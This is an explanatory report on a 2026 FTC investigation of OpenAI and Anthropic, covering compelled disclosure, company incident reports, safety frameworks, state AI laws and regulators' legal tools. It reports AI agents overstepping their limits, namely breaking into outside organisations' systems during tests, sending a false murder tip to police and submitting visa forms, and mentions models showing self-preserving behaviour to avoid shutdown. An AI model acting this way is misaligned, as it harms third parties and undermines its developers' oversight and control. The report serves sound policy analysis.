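# Compelled disclosure from AI developers and evaluators: what regulators' demands for documents and testimony can reveal about safety practice

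## The FTC investigation of 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Compelled disclosure is the use of a legal order to obtain documents, written answers or testimony that a company or person would otherwise keep private. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent such orders to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In the preceding months, both companies had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. How much such an order can reveal about an AI company's safety practices, beyond what the company already publishes, depends on the law behind the order, what records exist and who gets to question the people who made them.

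### The agency and its orders

The FTC is the federal agency that enforces US consumer protection law and, with the Justice Department, competition law. Commissioners head the agency and vote on its formal acts, and staff lawyers investigate. In autumn 2026 two commissioners were voting, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Meador, who approved an unrelated pricing study 2-0 on 28 October, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

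The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither rule sets a safety standard for AI, so a developer could run a reckless experiment without breaking either, provided it did not mislead or injure consumers. The FTC must therefore connect what it learns about safety practice to consumers before it can act.

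Compulsory process is any legal order to produce documents, answers or testimony. A civil investigative demand (CID) is a subpoena-like order that the FTC uses before any lawsuit to obtain documents, written answers or oral testimony. In November 2023 the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3-0 to authorise compulsory process for ten years in non-public investigations of AI products and services, so that staff could obtain CIDs more quickly. That authorisation was still in force in 2026.

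FTC staff use a CID to learn whether there is a case to bring. It is neither a lawsuit nor a finding of wrongdoing. After the investigation became public, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow.

In 2024 the FTC had already ordered OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, to supply information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It used 6(b) orders, which require a company to file a special report, usually for an industry study. The 2024 study concerned competition, while in the 2026 investigation the FTC is examining whether companies broke consumer protection law.

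### Developers, evaluators and their records

In this report, a developer is a company that trains and sells or deploys advanced AI models. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practice. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the most important evaluator here because both OpenAI and Anthropic used it to analyse safety incidents involving their agents, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

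An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skill by asking it to break into a practice server. The transcript is the record of that run. It contains each command the agent issued, each reply it got, and sometimes its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. If the agent left the practice server and got into someone's real one, the transcript would show when. The chain of thought might include a reason, though it is not guaranteed to be a true account of why the model acted.

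Developers normally keep transcripts inside the company. The public gets a system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses what to include. The card may cover an agent run in one sentence or omit it, and outsiders cannot check what it says against the transcript.

### From the summer to the public confirmation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to a spokesperson cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but accounts of the exact start conflict. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior FTC official told the New York Post on 30 September that Ferguson had begun it "a few weeks ago", but also that he had begun it before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI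 agents broke into an AI-sharing platform. These statements are hard to reconcile because OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. A start in June or early July would fit the spokesperson's "summer", the claim about Hugging Face, and the Post's description of an inquiry already months old.

The order of events gives some evidence of what the FTC is looking for. If the inquiry began before the best-known incident, something else prompted it, and the FTC did not explain what in its public confirmations.

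Those confirmations came on 30 September, within hours of the Post's story and a day after several developers had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined further comment, the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). An unnamed senior official told ABC News that the agency could issue formal demands for information, and ABC described the subject as alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). A senior official also told Reuters that the inquiry was industry-wide and included Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, Infobae reported.

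### The demands of October

On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios first reported the demands the next morning, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for information about potential consumer protection violations.

The spokesperson confirmed nothing further. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which separates what Axios stated itself from what it attributed to a source, notes that everything known about the contents comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to that person, each CID is more than 50 pages long and calls for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, marketing materials, and documents detailing privacy policies. Later stories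 repeated the list without the attribution, which has made it look more certain than it is. The list is still plausible, because an agency that has to prove deception needs the claims a company made to customers and the internal records that would support or contradict them, and the list includes both.

What counts as a "security incident" in the demands is unknown, but the companies' own disclosures suggest that the phrase could cover very different events. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. By the company's account, as Keith reported it, the models reached only publicly available information. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report in July, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands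 testimony from Anthropic executives*. A demand that named only "hacking" would cover the break-in but miss the website visits and the false report.

The same unnamed source told Axios that the FTC would next seek testimony from top executives at both companies, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relayed. The source said the agency would later send demands to third-party AI organisations.

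The testimony demands followed on Monday 26 October. An FTC spokesperson told Axios that the agency had sent them to Anthropic executives that day and that individuals at other AI companies had also received them, but did not name the individuals or their companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Recipients answer FTC staff's questions under oath and in private, at a session the agency calls an investigational hearing.

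Those individuals may include someone at OpenAI, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI is the natural guess because it was the only other company known to have received a CID, but the FTC can also call witnesses from companies that have not yet received a document demand. According to UA.News, the agency did not confirm any similar demand when The Hill asked about OpenAI's leadership.

Anthropic was pitching investors on its initial public offering the same day. In its S-1, the registration document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, it warned that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning. The evidence doesn't support going that far, because the spokesperson said people elsewhere had also received demands, and Anthropic may stand out only because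 it is the one company the FTC was willing to name.

### METR's position, and the record to December

News reports differ on METR's role in the investigation. CBS News reported that the FTC planned to request information from it. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) listed it as a subject alongside the two developers, and NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, said the agency expected to "examine" it. The difference matters in practice because the FTC may want an organisation's records either because it suspects that organisation or because the organisation knows something about another. METR tests other companies' models and had looked into incidents at both developers, so it seems more likely to be a witness. The FTC has not said which role it has in mind for METR.

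There is also no public sign that METR has received a demand. The two CIDs of 14 October went to developers, and the claim that third parties would receive demands later comes from the unnamed source. After the testimony demands of 26 October, Infobae reported that the FTC had not identified the Anthropic executives, had set no public date for their testimony and had announced no legal action against either company. A non-exhaustive search on 4 December 2026 found no reports of later steps by the FTC, such as serving METR or calling OpenAI's executives, and no reports that anyone had testified. Because the investigation is non-public, all of these things could have happened without being reported.

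In November, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents, two days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa (*Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*). Both actions are separate from the FTC's investigation.

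### Ferguson's view of the agents, and the companies' replies

Ferguson, the agency's chairman, commented on the incidents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, five days before the agency confirmed the investigation. He said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talk of agents that break loose and have desires of their own. AI companies had described their systems that way, he said, but later reviews of the audit trails (logs of what a system was told and what it did) had shown the systems carrying out instructions. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quoted him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* summarised his view as being that the developers who instruct agents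 would be the ones liable for harm.

He also thought existing law was sufficient. The FTC already acts against companies that fail to disclose data breaches, and he suggested that this authority could extend to AI developers.

Ferguson made a factual claim and a legal one, and the legal claim could hold even if the factual one were wrong. The Associated Press described the same disclosures as cases of agents going beyond human instructions. Both descriptions can be true of a single run. If an agent is told to pass a hacking test and attacks a server outside the test to do so, it has followed its instruction but has also done something nobody authorised. The developer might be held responsible under either description, for what it ordered or for letting a capable agent run without adequate limits. To decide which description fits better, an investigator would need the wording of the task,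 the agent's permissions and some evidence of what the staff expected. In his reported remarks, made nearly three weeks before the first reported CIDs, Ferguson did not identify the audit trails he meant or say whether the FTC had seen them.

His position has also changed, or at least has a new target. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls his argument that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because others could misuse it stretches the agency's authority. The two views can be reconciled, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas in the Hugging Face case the developer was running the agents itself.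 The reasoning is harder to apply when a paying customer gives the instruction, since the customer is then the one using the tool. But a consumer protection agency ordinarily deals with products that customers are using.

Ferguson also has a second way to learn about incidents. According to Infobae, he co-chairs a White House task force on AI that has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

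The companies have said little in reply, and neither responded immediately when the investigation became public. After the CIDs arrived, OpenAI told Axios that safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the FTC, while Anthropic did not answer questions from the technology site Ars Technica, as Infobae reported. Anthropic made its most substantial public comment in its S-1, where it told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Companies include such warnings in an S-1 to disclose possible risks, and this one is not an admission of a violation.

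## What developers already disclose voluntarily, and where it stops

FTC staff can learn a lot about OpenAI and Anthropic before anyone answers an order. Both companies publish policies on dangerous models, test results for the models they release and, since July 2026, accounts of what their agents did on other organisations' computers. Anthropic has also filed an S-1 of about 400 pages. How far an investigator can rely on each document depends on who wrote it, whether anyone outside the company can check it and the consequences of an error.

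### Safety frameworks, and a pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards it will apply to models that have them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company writes the policy, judges its own compliance and can change the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

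A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which would make nobody safer. But Anthropic also judges how large its lead is, so outsiders can't enforce the new condition any more easily than the old pledge. People who chose Claude in January because of the pledge had no say in its removal.

The company's later conduct was more cautious than the framework's new text required. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company halted some cyber evaluations after its summer incidents and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the time of the post, most of that training had resumed with a new classifier to detect the behaviour, while some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. Grande (2026) reported that, on 30 November, the leaders of both Anthropic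 and OpenAI cited their voluntary pauses while urging tighter rules. The framework was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do. An investigator testing a safety claim against the policy needs the version in force on the day the company made the claim.

### System cards and incident posts

Outside evaluators sometimes contribute tests to a system card, but the developer chooses what to report from them. Even a card that describes every test accurately can give a poor idea of how the model will behave in other situations.

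Anthropic reported two recurring problems after reviewing its cybersecurity incidents. Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Earlier system cards had described both problems, but Anthropic considered the incidents more serious than anything in those cards. The cards may still have been accurate when Anthropic published them, because its tests may never have produced the worse behaviour. To determine whether Anthropic had seen that behaviour and left it out, an investigator would need the internal test results that existed on the publication date, which the cards don't contain.

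Incident posts are easier to check because another party to the incident usually has records. Anthropic's report of 9 October listed four types of unintended behaviour, including running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the affected organisations, saying that some had asked not to be named, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

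Two of those organisations supplied details. Philadelphia police published the date of the false murder tip and reported that their spam filter had caught it. A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, all incomplete and none processed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported. Both accounts support the company's view that little harm resulted, and both include facts that Anthropic's report left out. Readers don't get such facts when the affected party stays silent or never noticed the incident.

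The police could not see why the model had done it, so that part of the story rests on Anthropic's reading of its own transcript. Staff had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. Anthropic concluded that the model was generating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it without the transcript and the full instructions.

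If a system card or an incident post turns out to be wrong, the developer is usually embarrassed and corrects it. State law now also penalizes some false statements, and the FTC can act if the error amounts to deception.

### The S-1

Anthropic made its S-1 registration statement public on 26 October. Its lawyers and executives drafted the document, but federal securities law dictates what it must cover. A company cannot sell shares to the public without one, so the disclosure is voluntary only in the sense that Anthropic chose to go public. SEC staff review such filings for missing or unclear disclosure but do not audit a company's safety tests. Errors carry a much heavier sanction than they do in a system card, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company intended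 to mislead them.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic told investors that its models may take harmful actions on their own, that its insurance and contracts may not cover the damage, and that some models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid being shut down. It also acknowledged that it may discover some capabilities only after release, and that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the company said it would keep testing models before release but could not guarantee that its measures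 would work.

These admissions are useful to a consumer protection agency, which can compare them with the company's marketing. If Anthropic told investors that it may find dangerous capabilities only after release, but told customers that its testing finds them beforehand, the FTC would want to know which statement Anthropic's staff believed.

Companies write risk factors in the conditional, though, and include nearly everything, so an existing problem can look like a remote one. Courts have set some limits on this. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Google's parent could have misled investors by warning that privacy failures might happen when it already knew of one. A warning that models "may" act in harmful ways could mislead investors in the same way if the filing doesn't also say that models have already done so.

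Curi's report on the FTC inquiry mentioned only the warning of significant costs and changes to model design. Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Newsbeast's account adds selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff. Investors cannot learn from any of this what the FTC asked for.

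In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading that the filing plays down both the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This is one critic's judgement, but he describes a real incentive. A company selling shares wants to disclose enough to avoid a lawsuit without frightening buyers, and neither aim requires a full account of its safety practice.

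### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

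The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

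The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and the text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

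For an investigator, the more important limit is that none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything. The internal team and the outside auditor report their findings to the company's board. If the signatories do what they promised, they will create new audit reports and board papers about safety controls, which the public will not see but a regulator could obtain with a CID.

### How long disclosure took

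One test of self-policing is how long a company takes to notice a problem and then tell people about it. The dates are most complete for the false police tip. Claude submitted it on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The company told the police 9 days after that, on 7 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026). Freedom Bunker is openly hostile to Anthropic, but its date agrees with the police statement that the company had notified them that week. Anthropic published its report on 9 October, 83 days after the tip.

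News reports date the other events only by month, so the table gives a range for those.

| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | When it became public | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of three breaches of outside organisations (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Late July | 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| First visa application (Anthropic) | May | Late September | 9 October | 131 to 161 |
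| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 83 |
| Nineteen further visa applications (Anthropic) | August | Late September | 9 October | 39 to 69 |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | No date reported | No date reported | Apology in September | Unknown |

The April date comes from the Anadolu Agency's report on the July disclosure. The months of the visa applications come from a State Department official cited in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The discovery date for the visa forms is based on the assumption that they were among the government-related incidents that the White House says Anthropic found in late September.

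The Medicare case would be a useful comparison because it involves a foreign government and the other developer, OpenAI. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website, but gives neither the date of the break-in nor the date OpenAI learned of it. Without those dates, the apology does not show how quickly OpenAI responded.

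By Anthropic's dates, 72 of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police passed before anyone at the company noticed. Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable" and blamed both detection and reporting, though detection appears to have been the larger failure.

The July review helps to explain why. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic published them quickly, little more than a week after OpenAI's announcement, but it described the search as a review of cybersecurity evaluations. The false tip came from a different kind of test, in which the model was practising ordinary tasks on web pages. Claude had sent it 12 days before Anthropic published the July results, and the company took another 60 days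 to find it.

The July post disclosed that three incidents had turned up in 141,006 runs, but not how many runs of other kinds Anthropic had left unsearched. A legal order could compel Anthropic to disclose that number, along with the search terms and the dates on which staff first raised concerns. An order could not directly reveal incidents that nobody had yet found, but it could compel Anthropic to hand over the transcripts in which someone might find them.

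### The case for leaving disclosure to the companies

Anthropic found the July and October incidents by searching its own records. The visa forms were incomplete and the police tip was in a spam folder, so these events might never have become public if the company had not disclosed them. A regulator that responds to such reports with subpoenas gives other developers a reason to search less thoroughly, or to have lawyers control what staff write down. The FTC sent its civil investigative demands five days after Anthropic's October report. It had opened the investigation months earlier, so the report cannot have caused it, but other companies may still consider the timing when deciding whether to publish an incident.

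The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report their own inadvertent violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The agency gives up some punishments, and in return pilots report mistakes that no inspector would have found.

The timing of the AI disclosures weakens the argument, however, because outside events prompted both companies' searches. Anthropic began its July search because OpenAI had announced a break-in, and Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Trump administration officials have also repeatedly complained that Anthropic was not transparent and reported incidents late, according to Emarat Al Youm's *أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها قُبيل أضخم اكتتاب عام* (2026). Those officials were already in dispute with the company over military use of its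 models, so they are not neutral, but the 81 days in Philadelphia give their complaint some support.

Voluntary disclosure also makes a developer that searches for problems and publishes them look worse than one that never searched, because the public can't tell whether a company with no reported problems has checked for any. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report and requiring serious accidents to be reported. The fear of punishing candour is therefore a good reason to treat prompt reports leniently, but a much weaker reason to leave reporting optional or to avoid questioning companies that stayed silent.

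### What the law now requires

California became the first state to require large AI developers to publish their safety protocols when its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law also requires developers to report safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). A safety framework is therefore no longer purely voluntary for the largest developers. They still write their own, but the law requires them to follow it. They may change it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 remains lawful under that rule.

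SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, by thezvi's count, so publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

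The reporting duty is narrower than its press coverage suggests. Jacobs's summary includes autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive models. The statute defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
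- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Neither a false tip in a spam folder nor the visa forms meet any of these definitions. The three breaches probably don't either, unless the records show deception of the last kind.

Where the duty applies, the developer must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic told Philadelphia police 9 days after discovery, so a similar delay would have met the ordinary California deadline. The 72 days before discovery would not have counted. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The law also lets developers redact their published documents to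 protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator has a specific record to request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after all the incidents in the table. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, a deadline that a nine-day wait would miss. The state's attorney general can sue developers that fail to file reports or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

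The federal requirement is broader than either state law and much less certain. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Ferguson helps lead under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its second set of incidents, administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. According to Geo News, the FTC's director of public affairs, Joe Gabriel Simonson, wrote that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Those statements include no threshold of death, injury or damage, so they would cover the false tip.

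Officials have not publicly cited a statute behind the requirement. A presidential task force needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose a legal duty on private companies. The executive order Trump signed on 29 September concerns the government's use of the words "super intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported that the Force's assignment was to review how agencies learn of AI incidents and to recommend improvements within 120 days, including under authorities the government already has. UA.News found no stated means of checking compliance with the requirement and no penalty for ignoring it.

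Clayton's remarks add to the doubt. On 17 October, eight days after officials announced the requirement, he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). If mandatory reporting was still under consideration, the October announcement is best read as a strong request. A developer might break no law by refusing, but it would be refusing a body that Ferguson helps lead, and his agency can issue CIDs.

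## Choosing the legal instrument

A developer can decline all or part of a voluntary request for safety records, but it risks a fine or a court case if it does the same with a legal order. The FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) in October 2026, but it could have ordered an industry study instead, and state, congressional and European officials had their own powers to compel disclosure. The table compares these options, using California to represent the states because OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based there.

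| Instrument | Purpose | Who can issue it | Who must answer | What it can demand | Time to respond | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID (FTC Act, section 20) | Investigate unfair or deceptive practices or antitrust violations | A commissioner, under a Commission resolution | Any person or legal entity that may have relevant material | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | A reasonable period stated in the demand | Court order, then contempt |
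| 6(b) order (FTC Act, section 6) | Study business practices | A commissioner, under a Commission resolution | People and companies whose business affects commerce, except banks and some others | Written reports and answers, in practice with supporting documents | Stated in the order; 45 days in January 2024 | Court order; daily fine for a report still missing 30 days after notice |
| California attorney general's subpoena | Investigate matters under state law | The attorney general or a delegated officer | Witnesses and holders of records within reach of the state's courts | Documents, written answers, testimony | Stated in the subpoena | Court order, then contempt |
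| Congressional subpoena | Inform legislation and oversight | A committee, or its chair where the rules allow | People and organisations within US jurisdiction | Documents and testimony | Stated in the subpoena | One to twelve months in jail and a fine; the Senate can also sue |
| Request for information (EU AI Act, Article 91) | Check compliance with the Act | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Required documentation and other necessary information | Stated in the request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
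| Model access (EU AI Act, Article 92) | Evaluate a model where information is insufficient, or investigate systemic risk | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Access through programming interfaces and other tools, including source code | Stated in the request | Same fine as under Article 91 |

### Investigating a suspected violation with a CID

Under section 20 of the FTC Act (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code), the FTC can send a civil investigative demand (CID) to anyone it has reason to believe may have material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient need not be a suspect, so a customer, contractor or former employee can receive one. Whether a nonprofit such as METR can receive one is a separate question. The FTC can also demand records and then question the people who wrote them.

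When a company responds to a civil investigative demand (CID), someone who knows how it gathered the documents must certify under oath that the company has handed over everything the demand covers. The company must also answer each written question fully under oath or state an objection. A developer may be free to leave an embarrassing test out of a system card, but if a CID covers that test and the developer withholds it without objecting, the certificate is false.

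Every CID must also state the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably know more about the FTC's legal theory than the public does.

FTC staff cannot issue a civil investigative demand (CID) on their own authority. The commissioners must adopt a resolution that authorises the investigation and defines its subject, and a commissioner must sign each demand. The statute forbids them to delegate the signature. Congress added these rules in 1980, when critics accused the agency of demanding records too freely. A CID can force a company to hand over records before anyone has accused it of wrongdoing, so Congress made the agency's leaders answerable for issuing one.

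A broad resolution, such as the FTC's ten-year one on AI, weakens this check. If the October CIDs relied on it, one signature was enough to issue them, and the commissioners did not have to vote on whether to investigate the agents' break-ins. The three people who approved the resolution could not have considered those incidents, and none of them was still voting at the FTC in autumn 2026. But a broad resolution lets the agency act faster, which matters when companies routinely delete old messages.

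### Studying an industry with a 6(b) order

A 6(b) order suits a question about how an industry works. The FTC can use one to ask companies about their business, conduct, practices and management without naming a suspected violation. If it sends the same questions to several companies, staff can compare the answers.

A 6(b) order is a poor way to investigate a particular company for deception. Section 20 requires the FTC to follow the CID procedure when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, even if it is using its section 6 powers. A 6(b) order also does not let staff question witnesses in person. The penalty for a late report was $100 a day in the original statute, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $698 by 2025, an amount a large developer would hardly notice. But the Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, Commerce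 and Trade*.

The FTC's January 2024 study of AI partnerships covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons for them, and for details of any influence over product releases and governance. It also asked for the companies' analyses of competition, information about the supply of AI inputs, and what they had told other governments about these subjects. The commissioners voted 3-0 to send the orders, and the five recipients had 45 days to answer.

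FTC staff published their report in January 2025, about a year later. It described the cloud companies' rights to share revenue and influence decisions, and warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported the report only in part. The public learned about contracts it could not otherwise have compared, but the report did not decide whether any company had broken the law.

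The orders the FTC issued in September 2025 came closer to safety practice. They went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, which all offered chatbots that could act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm before and after release, how they protected children, and what they told users and parents about the risks. It also asked how they made money from engagement and used personal information from conversations. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, said the FTC wanted to know how often the chatbots had sexually themed conversations with minors.

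The vote was again 3-0. The announcement gave no deadline for the answers and did not promise a public report. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024.

The chatbot study shows that the FTC may choose a 6(b) order even when someone has alleged a specific harm. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, and cites reports that companies had known about some risks and not disclosed them. Meador supported a study because it was still unclear whether and why leading models behaved as alleged. He wrote that targeted law enforcement inquiries could follow if the facts suggested a violation. A company's answers to a 6(b) order may therefore have legal consequences.

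A similar study could fill the gap left by Anthropic's July report, which gave no count of the runs the company had not searched. The FTC could ask every large developer how many agent runs could have reached the internet, how many of those it had searched and what it found. A company that had never searched would have to say so. The FTC could also send CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would not produce an industry-wide comparison but are better suited to finding out whether either company misled its customers.

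With either instrument, what the FTC can obtain depends heavily on how the order defines a document. Section 20 lists books, memoranda, communications and charts, along with any "other document". The FTC's October 2026 orders on personalised pricing used a much more detailed definition, which according to National Law Review covered chats, direct messages, employees' own devices and content in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. If an engineer at a developer asked a model to summarise an incident and then to soften the summary for publication, the FTC could obtain the prompts and both versions under that definition. The definition in the October CIDs is not public.

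### Demands from state attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and most can demand records before they sue. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas and written questions under sections 11180 to 11191 of the state's Government Code. No commission has to vote, and the attorney general can delegate the power to officers in the department, so state officials can act with fewer formal approvals than the FTC.

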